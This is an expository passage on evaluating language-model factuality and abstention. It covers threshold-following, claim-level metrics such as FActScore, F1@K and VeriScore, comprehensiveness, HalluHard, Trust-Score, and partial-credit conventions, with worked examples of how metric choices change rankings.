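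He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which would otherwise dominate training. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore learn to respond to many thresholds, though 81% is short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA Verified, a larger version missed its targets by 37 percentage points on average. It could answer very few of the questions correctly, and learning to respond to the threshold didn't enable it to estimate reliably which ones.

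Other attempts have had less success. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with stated thresholds and tested it at two new ones. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points, even when the training reward depended on the threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but asking it to reply in a few words raised that to at least 93%.

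### From small models to frontier ones

Moon's figures describe open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and don't apply directly to the strongest models. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. The wording stayed the same between 50% and 90%, so mentioning abstention alone can't explain the increase. When Moon tested the final versions of the four small models on similar questions, they also scored lower at 75% and 90% than a model that always abstains would, but none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%.

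Whether a model follows a stated threshold depends on more than its size. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But OLMo 3.1 32B's abstention rose by only a point in the main test, and RiskEval found that abstention stayed flat in several much larger models. Training also matters. The 2025 paper on behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning reports that a trained 4-billion-parameter model can match frontier models at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

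Frontier models probably respond to a stated threshold more than small models do, but too weakly and only under some prompts. None of these studies included today's leading models, so evaluators should measure the response of each model they test.

### Reading an abstention rate

A high abstention rate under a strict rule shows that the model can decline and that this prompt led it to do so, but not that the threshold had any influence. A good score doesn't show that the threshold had an influence either. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at a threshold of 75%, well above the score for always abstaining, although it abstained slightly less often at a threshold of 90% (37%) than at 50% (40%).

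An evaluator who wants to claim that a model follows the threshold should report these figures beside the abstention rate:

- the rate at several thresholds with the same wording, and the rate when the prompt allows abstention but states no threshold
- the share of questions that the model declines at one threshold and answers at a stricter one
- the accuracy of its answers at each threshold
- how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly, compared with a confidence filter at the same coverage

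The last comparison is the least stable across checkpoints. For every 100 abstentions, Moon's checkpoints declined about 7 more answerable questions than a filter based on their own true-or-false judgements, but the difference for individual checkpoints ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more.

The report should also say how the grader recognizes an abstention. Without the reply line, models in Moon's study declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies, and another 7.7% were counted as abstentions only by a judge, a language model used for grading. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of the second kind, so searching the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" would find almost none of them. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% according to the judge and 1% according to the phrase search.

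## Counting supported and unsupported claims in long answers

The questions in the last section had short answers, so one grade per answer was enough. But a biography or a page of medical advice can contain dozens of claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in short biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. One grade per sentence would hide this mix, so evaluators grade each claim.

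### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that state one thing each. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" becomes two claims.
2. The model rewrites any claim that can't stand alone, for instance by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie".
3. A search program looks for evidence about each claim.
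4. A judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
5. The evaluator adds up the labels.

FActScore's automatic version finds five Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks the judge whether the claim is true or false. The meaning of "supported" depends on the evidence used. A web search roughly tests whether a claim is true, while checking only the documents the system received, as the RAGAS toolkit does for its "faithfulness" score, tests whether the system kept to its sources.

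### Claim precision and FActScore

If an answer makes n claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

claim precision = S / n

A system's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its answers, excluding questions it declined. In the original test, people checked biographies of 183 individuals against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Counting each abstention as zero would lower ChatGPT's score to 50.0% and roughly halve its lead over InstructGPT.

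Precision also favours answers with few claims. Suppose answer X contains 5 claims, all supported, and answer Y to the same question contains 40, of which 30 are supported. X has a precision of 100% and Y only 75%, although Y has six times as many supported claims.

Real systems differ in the same way. The first three columns below come from the project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore*. The last two are estimates made by multiplying those averages.

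| System (2023) | Answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | Supported claims per request | Unsupported claims per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 39 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 22 | 9 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17.1 | 55.6% | 10 | 8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 77% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 18 | 21 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT have almost the same FActScore, but GPT-4 supplied nearly twice as much supported content. Alpaca ranks well above Vicuna by FActScore but supplied about half as much supported content.

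Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the start, so a system can often raise its precision by stopping early. But in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), a model trained to prefer its shortest answers made very few claims and still had poor precision.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore ignores omissions, and recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims beside it. Their software also has a length penalty, which isn't part of the definition in their paper. According to the code, of which uithub hosts a copy, an answer with 10 claims or fewer has its precision multiplied by:

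exp(1 − 10/n)

The multiplier is 1 for 10 claims, 0.37 for 5 and about 0.0001 for 1. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that without a penalty, an answer with a single correct fact would score 100% and beat a long answer that was 99% accurate. With the penalty, X drops to 0.37 and Y stays at 0.75.

The penalty has two weaknesses. It treats an answer with 11 claims the same as one with 100. It also makes a short answer worse than none, because the code leaves abstentions out of the average. A system that can give only one correct fact about a person scores almost zero if it states that fact and loses nothing if it declines, so the penalty wrongly discourages partial answers.

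### F1@K and the price of brevity

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a method that checks claims with Google searches. It also added a measure of recall, meaning how much of the desired content an answer supplies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted the same formulas:

precision = S / n

recall = min(S / K, 1)

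F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. At K = 20, X has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/20, so its score is 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. Y has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so its score is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86.

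| | K = 5 | K = 7 | K = 20 | K = 64 | K = 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X (5 of 5 supported) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Answer Y (30 of 40 supported) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

X scores higher when K is 6 or less, and Y scores higher at any larger K. K therefore determines how heavily short answers are penalized, much as L determines the penalty for wrong answers. K doesn't measure the harm done by Y's 10 unsupported claims. If each of them cancelled the value of three supported claims, Y would be worth 30 − 30 = 0 and X would be worth 5, yet Y would still score higher at every K from 7 up.

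The formula also implies a threshold for adding a claim. While S is below K, it simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected score to 2(S + p)/(n + 1 + K). The expected score rises if p is greater than S/(n + K), which is half the current score. At K = 20, X scores 0.40, so adding any claim with more than a 20% chance of being supported raises its expected score. An error penalty of only 0.25 would set the same threshold. The threshold cannot exceed 50% in this range, however dangerous an error would be.

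Once S reaches K, recall can't rise any further. Another claim then helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than roughly the answer's current precision. For Y at K = 20, that precision is 75%. The same score can therefore encourage guessing in a short answer and discourage it in a long one.

F1@K gives an abstention a score of 0 because it contains no supported claims (S = 0). An answer with 40 unsupported claims and no supported ones also scores 0, so a system that has no reliable answer cannot lower its score by guessing. The same is true under plain accuracy. FActScore leaves abstentions out.

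The choice of K can change a score greatly. On LongFact, *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. GPT-4 Turbo had the best F1@64, 95.0, but its score fell to 66.4 at K = 178. These figures imply roughly 40 supported claims in a typical Haiku answer and 90 in one from GPT-4 Turbo. Values of K this high make sense only if the prompt asks for a long answer. *FactAlign* (2024), which used K = 100, followed SAFE in asking for as many details and examples as possible. Someone who wants a short answer would probably choose a much lower K.

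### VeriScore

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in an answer, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. SAFE's splitter produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim must describe one event or state and keep the details of time and place that identify it. The extracting model is also given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. Human raters preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

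VeriScore searches Google for each claim and gives the judge up to 10 results. A claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. When people labelled 320 claims this way, 55% were supported, 42% were inconclusive and under 3% were contradicted. A low VeriScore therefore doesn't show that an answer contains many false claims, since the search may have found too little evidence.

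The final score is the average F1@K over all prompts in a subject area. K is the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models being compared. Using the median avoids an arbitrary choice of K but makes each model's score depend on the other models. If adding wordier models raised K from 5 to 20, X's score would fall from 1.00 to 0.40 with no change in its content. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same K.

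A single K per subject area also doesn't account for differences between questions. "When did she die?" needs one claim, while "What caused the war?" may need 20. An evaluator with a mixed set of questions could set K separately for each kind, or at least show whether the ranking changes when K is halved or doubled.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the changes are to the models and searches used to compute the scores. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the commercial models in FActScore with open ones. GPT-4's score on the same biographies fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, though the ten systems ranked in the same order as under the main original version. A FActScore is therefore more useful for ranking systems scored by the same checker than for measuring how much of their output is true.

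Other methods check claims against more sources or use less computation. FActScore can mark a true claim as unsupported because the Wikipedia page it retrieved doesn't mention the claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) checks each claim against Wikipedia first and searches Google only for those that fail. This also takes less computation than SAFE, which puts each claim through several steps, and a long answer can contain hundreds of claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore.

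The scoring formula is still in use. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines recall as min(S/K, 1), and Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, use VeriScore as their main measure, calling its precision "factuality" and its recall "helpfulness". In their tests, training Qwen3-8B to abstain lowered its average score on five benchmarks from 65.6 to 30.2. Some drop is unavoidable when every declined prompt scores 0. The result shows that the model supplied much less content, but not how many unsupported claims the abstentions prevented.

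### Which supported claims are usable?

FActScore's human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant. They did this often with PerplexityAI, which sometimes copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about. Judging by the published figures, irrelevant claims seem to have stayed in the total, which lowered the score. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI from 71.5% to about 85%, ChatGPT from 58.3% to about 65% and InstructGPT from 42.5% to about 49%.

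SAFE uses a relevance check to remove irrelevant claims before grading. This stops true but useless remarks from earning credit, but it can also leave errors uncounted. Song and colleagues found that the check sometimes removed claims it should have kept. VeriScore has no relevance check, so any verifiable claim with support counts toward recall.

Irrelevant claims should not count as usable output, but those without support should still count as unsupported claims, because a reader may believe and act on a false aside. Filtering irrelevant claims out of both counts makes the arithmetic simpler but lets systems make errors in those claims without penalty.

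An answer made up of relevant claims may still leave out important information. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Counting supported claims can't detect this omission, however high K is.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

To find such gaps, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, take the list from a set of reference texts about the question:

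comprehensiveness = facts covered / (facts covered + facts missing)

They tested three ways of finding the covered and missing facts:

- **Comparing claims.** A model splits the answer and the reference texts into claims and drops the reference claims that don't bear on the question. It then checks which of the rest follow from something in the answer. Claims that imply each other count once.
- **Comparing answers to questions.** A model writes questions about the content, answers them separately from the response and from the reference texts, and compares the results.
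- **Asking directly.** A model reads the question, the response and the texts together and lists what the response covers and what it misses.

The first method is slow because it compares claims in pairs. With 40 claims in the answer and 60 in the reference texts, it makes 8,340 comparisons. It also performed worst, probably because it judged each pair without context.

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on responses that covered a known part of two conflicting sources. The best version of the direct method agreed with the expected result 85% of the time, and the best question-based version agreed 81% of the time. The question-based method depended much less on which model ran it and gave a more detailed list of gaps. The expected results were weak labels, which limited what the test could check.

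They then scored five models on 500 questions from a Reddit forum, giving each model three web texts to work from. gpt-oss-120b ranked first and Qwen 2.5 72B last under both methods, but gpt-oss-120b's measured coverage of the facts was 71% with the question-based method and 83% with the direct one. As with FActScore, the order of the models varied less between methods than the percentages did.

Comprehensiveness can change the comparison between X and Y. Suppose the reference texts contain 10 relevant facts. X's 5 claims cover 5 of them, while Y's 30 supported claims cover 6 and include 24 side details. X scores 50% and Y 60%, a much smaller gap than the one between 5 and 30 supported claims. Unlike with K, a developer can also use this measure to see which facts are missing.

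The measure depends on the reference texts being accurate and complete. If they contain a mistake, it penalizes an answer for leaving the mistake out. It also gives no credit for a correct and useful fact that none of the texts mention.

### Padding, repetition, splitting and one grave error

Hypothetical Answer Z has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and K is 20. The table shows how its scores change when someone alters the text or the way a checker splits it into claims.

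| Version of Answer Z | Supported / all claims | Precision | F1@20 | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12/20 | 60% | 0.60 | 8 |
| With 20 trivial true facts added | 32/40 | 80% | 0.89 | 8 |
| With each supported claim repeated in new words | 24/32 | 75% | 0.86 | 8 |
| With each supported claim split in two | 24/32 | 75% | 0.86 | 8 |
| With one supported claim replaced by a grave error | 11/20 | 55% | 0.55 | 9 |

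The first three changes give the user nothing new, yet they raise both scores sharply. Padding raises F1@K both by making errors a smaller share of the claims and by raising recall until S reaches K. A relevance check would remove some trivial facts, but not those about the right subject, such as "Marie Curie was a person".

Removing repeated claims requires a checker that recognizes the same fact in different words. FActScore's code drops a repeated claim only if the wording is identical and both copies come from the same sentence. FActScore's definition assumes that pieces of information in the evidence don't overlap, but doesn't assume this of the claims in the answer.

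Splitting depends mostly on the evaluator's own model. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE turned one statement about a museum on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims:

- Longwood House is a place.
- It is a Napoleonic museum.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

If a single statement is split into four claims and only the last lacks support, an unsupported statement is scored as an answer with 75% precision. VeriScore reduces this problem by keeping a claim's details together. Comparing two systems would still be unfair if their answers were split into claims by different methods.

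The first three changes don't affect comprehensiveness, because its total comes from the reference texts, and repeating a claim or adding trivia doesn't cover another missing fact. They don't change the number of unsupported claims either. Reporting these two figures together is therefore safer than reporting precision with F1@K. Both are needed because an empty answer has no unsupported claims, and a very long one may cover everything.

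None of these measures accounts well for how serious an error is. If Z is medical advice and the new error is a tenfold overdose, F1@20 falls by 0.05, the same drop as for a misspelt street name. FActScore explicitly gives every claim equal weight. An evaluator could weight claims by the harm they would cause, as UtilityBench does for whole questions, but someone would have to set the weights.

A simpler option is to fail the whole response if any part of it is unsupported. Bouke (2026) labels responses this way in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, noting that one unsupported sentence can mislead a reader of an otherwise faithful summary. This rule prevents true claims from hiding an error, but it fails long answers more often. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 5 claims fails about 10% of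 the time and one with 40 fails 55% of the time. The rule also penalizes the street name and the overdose equally, so it suits answers in which almost any error matters.

### HalluHard

LongFact has become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 models got only about 1% of claims wrong on it, even without web access. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is prompted to cite a source for its factual claims.

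For the first three subjects, the checker extracts claims, searches for evidence in up to five rounds and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. SAFE sees only the short extracts that a search engine returns. A claim passes if the cited source exists and also supports the content:

hallucination rate = claims that fail / claims extracted and checked

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues use 100 opening questions per subject and check five random claims from each response. For programming they grade the whole response, which fails if it installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist. These were some of the results in February 2026, before the release of today's leading models:

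| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine shares of claims with shares of responses, so they have no simple meaning. With web search, Opus had a lower rate than GPT-5.2 on research and medicine but about twice its rate on programming.

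On research questions, searching cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still had content that the source didn't support. Some of those claims may be true. In a small sample, the checker agreed with human annotators on whether the source supported the content for 87.9% of claims, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

HalluHard doesn't measure usable content. It has no recall score and doesn't check whether a response answers the question or whether its code works as intended. Fan and colleagues recognize that short, uninformative answers can inflate precision, and argue that checking a fixed number of claims per response reduces the problem. This limit stops long answers from dominating the total, but a random sample of claims has the same expected error rate as the full answer. Five claims from X would give an error rate of 0%, and five from Y would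 give 25% on average. A response that declines and makes no claims adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

Brevity doesn't explain every good result. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning turned off to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, although the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,267 to 1,477. The benchmark would be more informative about systems that abstain if it also reported the share of questions each model answered, the total number of claims per response and the share of the necessary facts covered.

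## Scoring questions that can be answered only in part

Counting claims shows how much of an answer has support, but not whether the system answered the parts of the question that its evidence covers and withheld the rest. For example, the admissions assistant in the first section should answer the student's first two questions but not the third, about the grade average.

A single pass-or-fail grade doesn't suit a response that correctly answers only the part of a question that the material supports. A grader that requires a full answer fails it, and one that expects an abstention when the material is insufficient fails it for answering at all. A grader that passes any response containing a correct answer passes this one, but it also passes a response that adds an invented detail, such as a minimum grade average.

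### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort questions by whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer them. The context is sufficient if the documents support a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. The grader needs no reference answer, so an operator can apply the label to live questions. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory documents count as insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

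The label has only two values, so the student's material counts as insufficient, just as an empty page would. That is reasonable for questions with one final answer, where a missing fact often leaves nothing to report. It doesn't suit the student's question, because the material contains two of the three answers.

Even for single-answer questions, insufficient context is a poor reason to abstain automatically. The models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. They could answer some from training alone, guessed correctly between two options on others, and sometimes combined an incomplete document with something learned in training. For example, one question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in a sitcom, and the documents named the actresses but not their roles. Among the questions the models chose to answer, combining the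 context-sufficiency label with the model's own confidence raised the share answered correctly by 2–10%. Joren and colleagues leave a graded version of the label to future work.

### Mohammadi's part-level verdicts

Mohammadi's study has five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. Each scenario has six versions of the reference material: three that cover one part each, one that covers parts one and two, one that covers parts one and three, and one that covers all three. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

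The incomplete versions are meant to lead the model to a conclusion they don't support. One states that a migrant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but it doesn't state what the surcharge covers, so "healthcare is then free" is a natural but unsupported guess.

A judge model reads the material, the question and the response, and gives each part one of six verdicts:

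| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | What the response did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answered from the material only |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answered, but added an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Did not answer |
| Correct withholding | No | Made no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Made a claim |
| Refusal | Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds |

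The two models, claude-haiku-4-5 and llama3.1:8b, each answered every case five times under two prompts. The first prompt only supplied the material. The second also told the model to answer from the material alone and to say when the material didn't cover part of the question.

| Measure | Divided by | claude-haiku-4-5: without → with instruction | llama3.1:8b: without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
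| Unsupported claims | Uncovered parts | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
| Answers plus claims | Covered parts | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| Unnecessary withholding | Covered parts | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |
| Boundary accuracy | All parts | 0.54 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.87 |
| Refusals | All parts | 1% → 0% | 12% → 2% |

The first four measures leave out refused parts. This matters most for llama3.1:8b, which made unsupported claims on 161 of the 178 uncovered parts it didn't refuse. Counting its 22 refusals as correct withholding would lower its rate of unsupported claims from 90% to 81% and make the model look more reliable than it was.

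Without the instruction, both models filled most of the gaps. The instruction nearly stopped this, so the models are able to leave gaps unfilled but usually don't unless told how to use the material. It also made the smaller model withhold 7% of the parts it could have answered.

This is a pilot with two models and questions written by one person. One of the two models also served as the judge, and a stronger judge found more added claims. The rates also vary by topic. Without the instruction, claude-haiku-4-5 filled in 40% of the uncovered parts in the family rights scenario and 97% in the automated job applications scenario, with about 40 such parts in each. With the instruction, it was too close to perfect for these cases to distinguish it from a better model.

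### What boundary accuracy hides

Boundary accuracy is the share of parts that the system either answered from the material alone or correctly withheld. A system that withheld all 90 parts would be right on the 40 uncovered ones and wrong on the 50 covered ones, for a score of 0.44, the same as llama3.1:8b without the instruction. A system that answered every covered part from the material alone and invented an answer to every uncovered one would score 50/90, or 0.56, slightly above claude-haiku-4-5.

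The next table applies the published rates to the 90 parts, assuming the models refused none of them. An answer with an added claim is counted in both of the first two columns.

| System | Covered parts answered | Parts with an unsupported claim | Boundary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds everything | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| llama3.1:8b, without instruction | about 50 | about 49 | 0.44 |
| claude-haiku-4-5, without instruction | 50 | about 41 | 0.54 |
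| Fills every gap, otherwise perfect | 50 | 40 | 0.56 |
| llama3.1:8b, with instruction | about 47 | about 6 | 0.87 |

Choosing between the first two systems requires a penalty for errors, which boundary accuracy doesn't have. If an answered part earns 1 point and an unsupported claim loses L, llama3.1:8b without the instruction scores about 50 − 49L, and the silent system scores 0. The model is therefore worth using only if L is below about 1, meaning that an unsupported claim does less harm, on average, than an answered part does good. With the instruction, the break-even value of L rises to about 7.

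Boundary accuracy also depends on the mix of parts. If the test had 60 uncovered parts and 30 covered ones, a system that withheld everything would score 0.67. The measure also gives a correct answer with an added claim no more credit than no answer. The separate rates avoid both problems, but a reader needs all of them. A system that withholds everything has perfect rates for unsupported and added claims, and its failure appears only in the rate of unnecessary withholding.

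### Trust-Score

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation), count a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. Under this rule, the student's question is answerable, and declining all of it is an error. Joren and colleagues use the opposite rule for incomplete evidence.

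Their measure, Trust-Score, which appeared in its published form in 2025, is the plain average of three F1 scores:

- **Refusal quality** averages one F1 for declining unanswerable questions and another for answering answerable ones.
- **Answer correctness** is based on the share of the reference claims found in the documents that the response also states. Its precision averages this share over the questions the system answered, and its recall over the answerable questions.
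- **Citation quality** combines the share of statements that their citations support with the share of citations that are relevant.

Slides of the same title by DeCLaRe Lab use an example to show why citations alone are not enough. A user asks where Barack Obama was born, and the documents give only his date of birth. The response "born in Hawaii on August 4 1961" cites a document that supports the date but not the place, which the user asked for. Under Trust-Score, the correct response is a refusal.

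A response that answers the two covered parts of the student's question gets full marks for correctness, because the calculation ignores reference claims that the documents don't support. Adding an invented minimum grade average affects only the citation score. If every response in a test had two well-cited statements and one invented statement without a citation, 67% of statements would have support and citation F1 would be 80%. Trust-Score would fall by only about 7 points out of 100, whereas Mohammadi's unsupported-claim rate would be 100%.

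Averaging can also hide how little a system answers. The results here are for Llama 3 8B, used in two ways on the 948 ASQA test questions, of which 610 are answerable. In the first, the model sees two worked examples before each question. In the second, it answers without the documents, and a program then adds the closest matching ones as citations.

| Method | Questions answered | Refusal quality | Answer correctness | Citation quality | Trust-Score |
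|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 1.5% | 28.6 | 3.0 | 86.5 | 39.4 |
| Citations added afterwards | 77.5% | 53.3 | 33.0 | 28.0 | 38.1 |

Of the 948 questions, the method with the higher Trust-Score answered about 14, and the other answered about 735. Citation quality covers only the answers a system gives, so 14 well-cited answers were enough to put the first method ahead. By the same formulas, a system that answered one question, correctly and with perfect citations, would score about 42 and beat both. A system that declined every question would score 8.8.

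Song, Sim and colleagues publish the three components and the share of questions answered, so a careful reader can find the problem, which a leaderboard showing only the average would hide.

### Coarser answers

A system can also answer in part by being less precise, for instance by saying "the 1990s" when the answer is 1994. An evaluator can give this answer full, partial or no credit, or exclude the question. Excluding a question from an average has the same effect as giving it the system's average score on the other questions, so an imprecise answer from a good system effectively gets more credit than the same answer from a poor one.

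The choice affects which answer a system should give. Suppose a system is 30% sure of the year and 80% sure of the decade, and a wrong answer loses 1 point. These are the expected scores:

| Credit for a correct decade | "1994" | "The 1990s" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| None | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

A system asked for a year may be fairly sure only of the decade. If a partial answer earns no credit, as on AA-Omniscience, giving the decade can only lose points, so the system does better to withhold it, even though it is useful and probably right. Full credit would instead reward vaguer answers, because "the 20th century" is even less likely to be wrong than the decade.

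Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, deal with this by reporting two scores. They list reference answers from most to least specific. Accuracy gives full credit for a match at any level, while informativeness gives a match at level i a score of:

exp(−λ × (i − 1))

The most specific answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how fast credit falls as answers become less specific. At λ = 0.69, each step to a less specific answer halves the credit.

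Accepting coarser matches raised accuracy by only about 5 points when Google's PaLM 2 models answered in the ordinary way, because they rarely gave coarse answers. The gain was nearly 20 points when the system sampled several answers and reported what they had in common. For example, if a model gave three different dates in 1958 for an economist's birthday, the system would answer "1958". Some of the gain may be guesswork, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia without knowing the city.

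*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* replaces λ with a measure of how much a claim narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of entities the claim fits) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the coarser claim keeps about 70% of the information. A claim that is true of everyone, such as "is a person", scores zero, so trivial facts are not rewarded.

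The paper uses this measure to compare two ways to handle uncertain claims in long answers, deleting them and replacing them with coarser ones. Replacement lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve by 21% on average for biographies and by 13% for LongFact questions. Coverage here means information kept, so the gain depends on how much credit a coarse claim gets. Coverage also doesn't measure how useful the information is to a given reader. Someone choosing a country's embassy needs only "England", while someone looking for a birth certificate may need the district.

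### Hedged claims

Under Mohammadi's rules, hedged claims still count, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" is scored as a claim about an uncovered part. Otherwise, a system could bring its unsupported-claim rate to zero by adding "possibly" to every sentence.

In some work, though, raising an unconfirmed possibility is part of the job. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can diagnose emergency patients from the records available at admission. The reference lists only the diagnoses that the hospital eventually billed for, so naming a dangerous condition that a doctor rightly suspected and later ruled out counts as an error. A clinician working from the same records named 2.6 diagnoses per patient, compared with about 1.4 in the reference. Li and colleagues propose letting systems mark a diagnosis as suspected and earn credit for it.

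A hedge that halves both the reward and the penalty is never the best choice. Its expected score is half that of the plain claim, so the plain claim is better when that score is positive and abstaining is better when it is negative. Hedging is worthwhile only if it reduces the penalty by a larger proportion than the reward. Suppose a plain claim earns 1 if correct and loses 3 if wrong, while a hedged one earns 0.5 or loses 0.5. A system should then abstain below 50% confidence, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and state the claim plainly above that.

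### Claims stronger than their source

A system can make a claim coarser than its first answer, but it can also strengthen a claim beyond what the source supports. Strengthening was the main failure left in Mohammadi's study once the models had the instruction. They rarely added new facts, but they turned "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5", and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" into "you need explicit consent".

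Mohammadi counts a dropped qualifier as an added claim, as when "may" becomes "will" or "most" becomes "all". A paraphrase that keeps the meaning is acceptable, and so is advice that states no fact. Boundary accuracy therefore gives the strengthened answer no credit, even though most of it came from the material. That seems too harsh when "many job sites prohibit bots" becomes a flat "no", which makes the user more cautious than necessary. It seems right when an answer leads a student with a score of 6.5 to believe that it is enough everywhere, because the student may apply to a programme that requires 7.

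Evaluators can give partial credit when they can separate the core of a claim from its details. In *Where to Decompose*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for diagnoses based on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. A diagnosis that names the right condition but the wrong side of the body, or the wrong nerve root, earns part of the credit. The researchers generally ignore disagreements about severity, because physicians use different grading scales. Physicians helped to set the weights before any system was scored, so the researchers could not choose weights that favoured their own system.

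### How much the convention changes the result

Lee and colleagues also had to decide what to do with diagnoses that the measurements support but the physician's report doesn't mention. They compared a model trained on the task with a version that adds diagnoses from specialist models. Across 404 studies, the additions raised the number of matched diagnoses from 414 to 452 and cut the number missed from 108 to 75. Unsupported extras rose from 32 to 39, and extras with support in the measurements from 50 to 89. F1 can be calculated from these counts under three conventions, with full credit for every match:

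| Supported extras | Original model | With specialists | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors | 0.813 | 0.817 | +0.003 |
| Excluded | 0.855 | 0.888 | +0.033 |
| Counted as correct | 0.869 | 0.905 | +0.036 |

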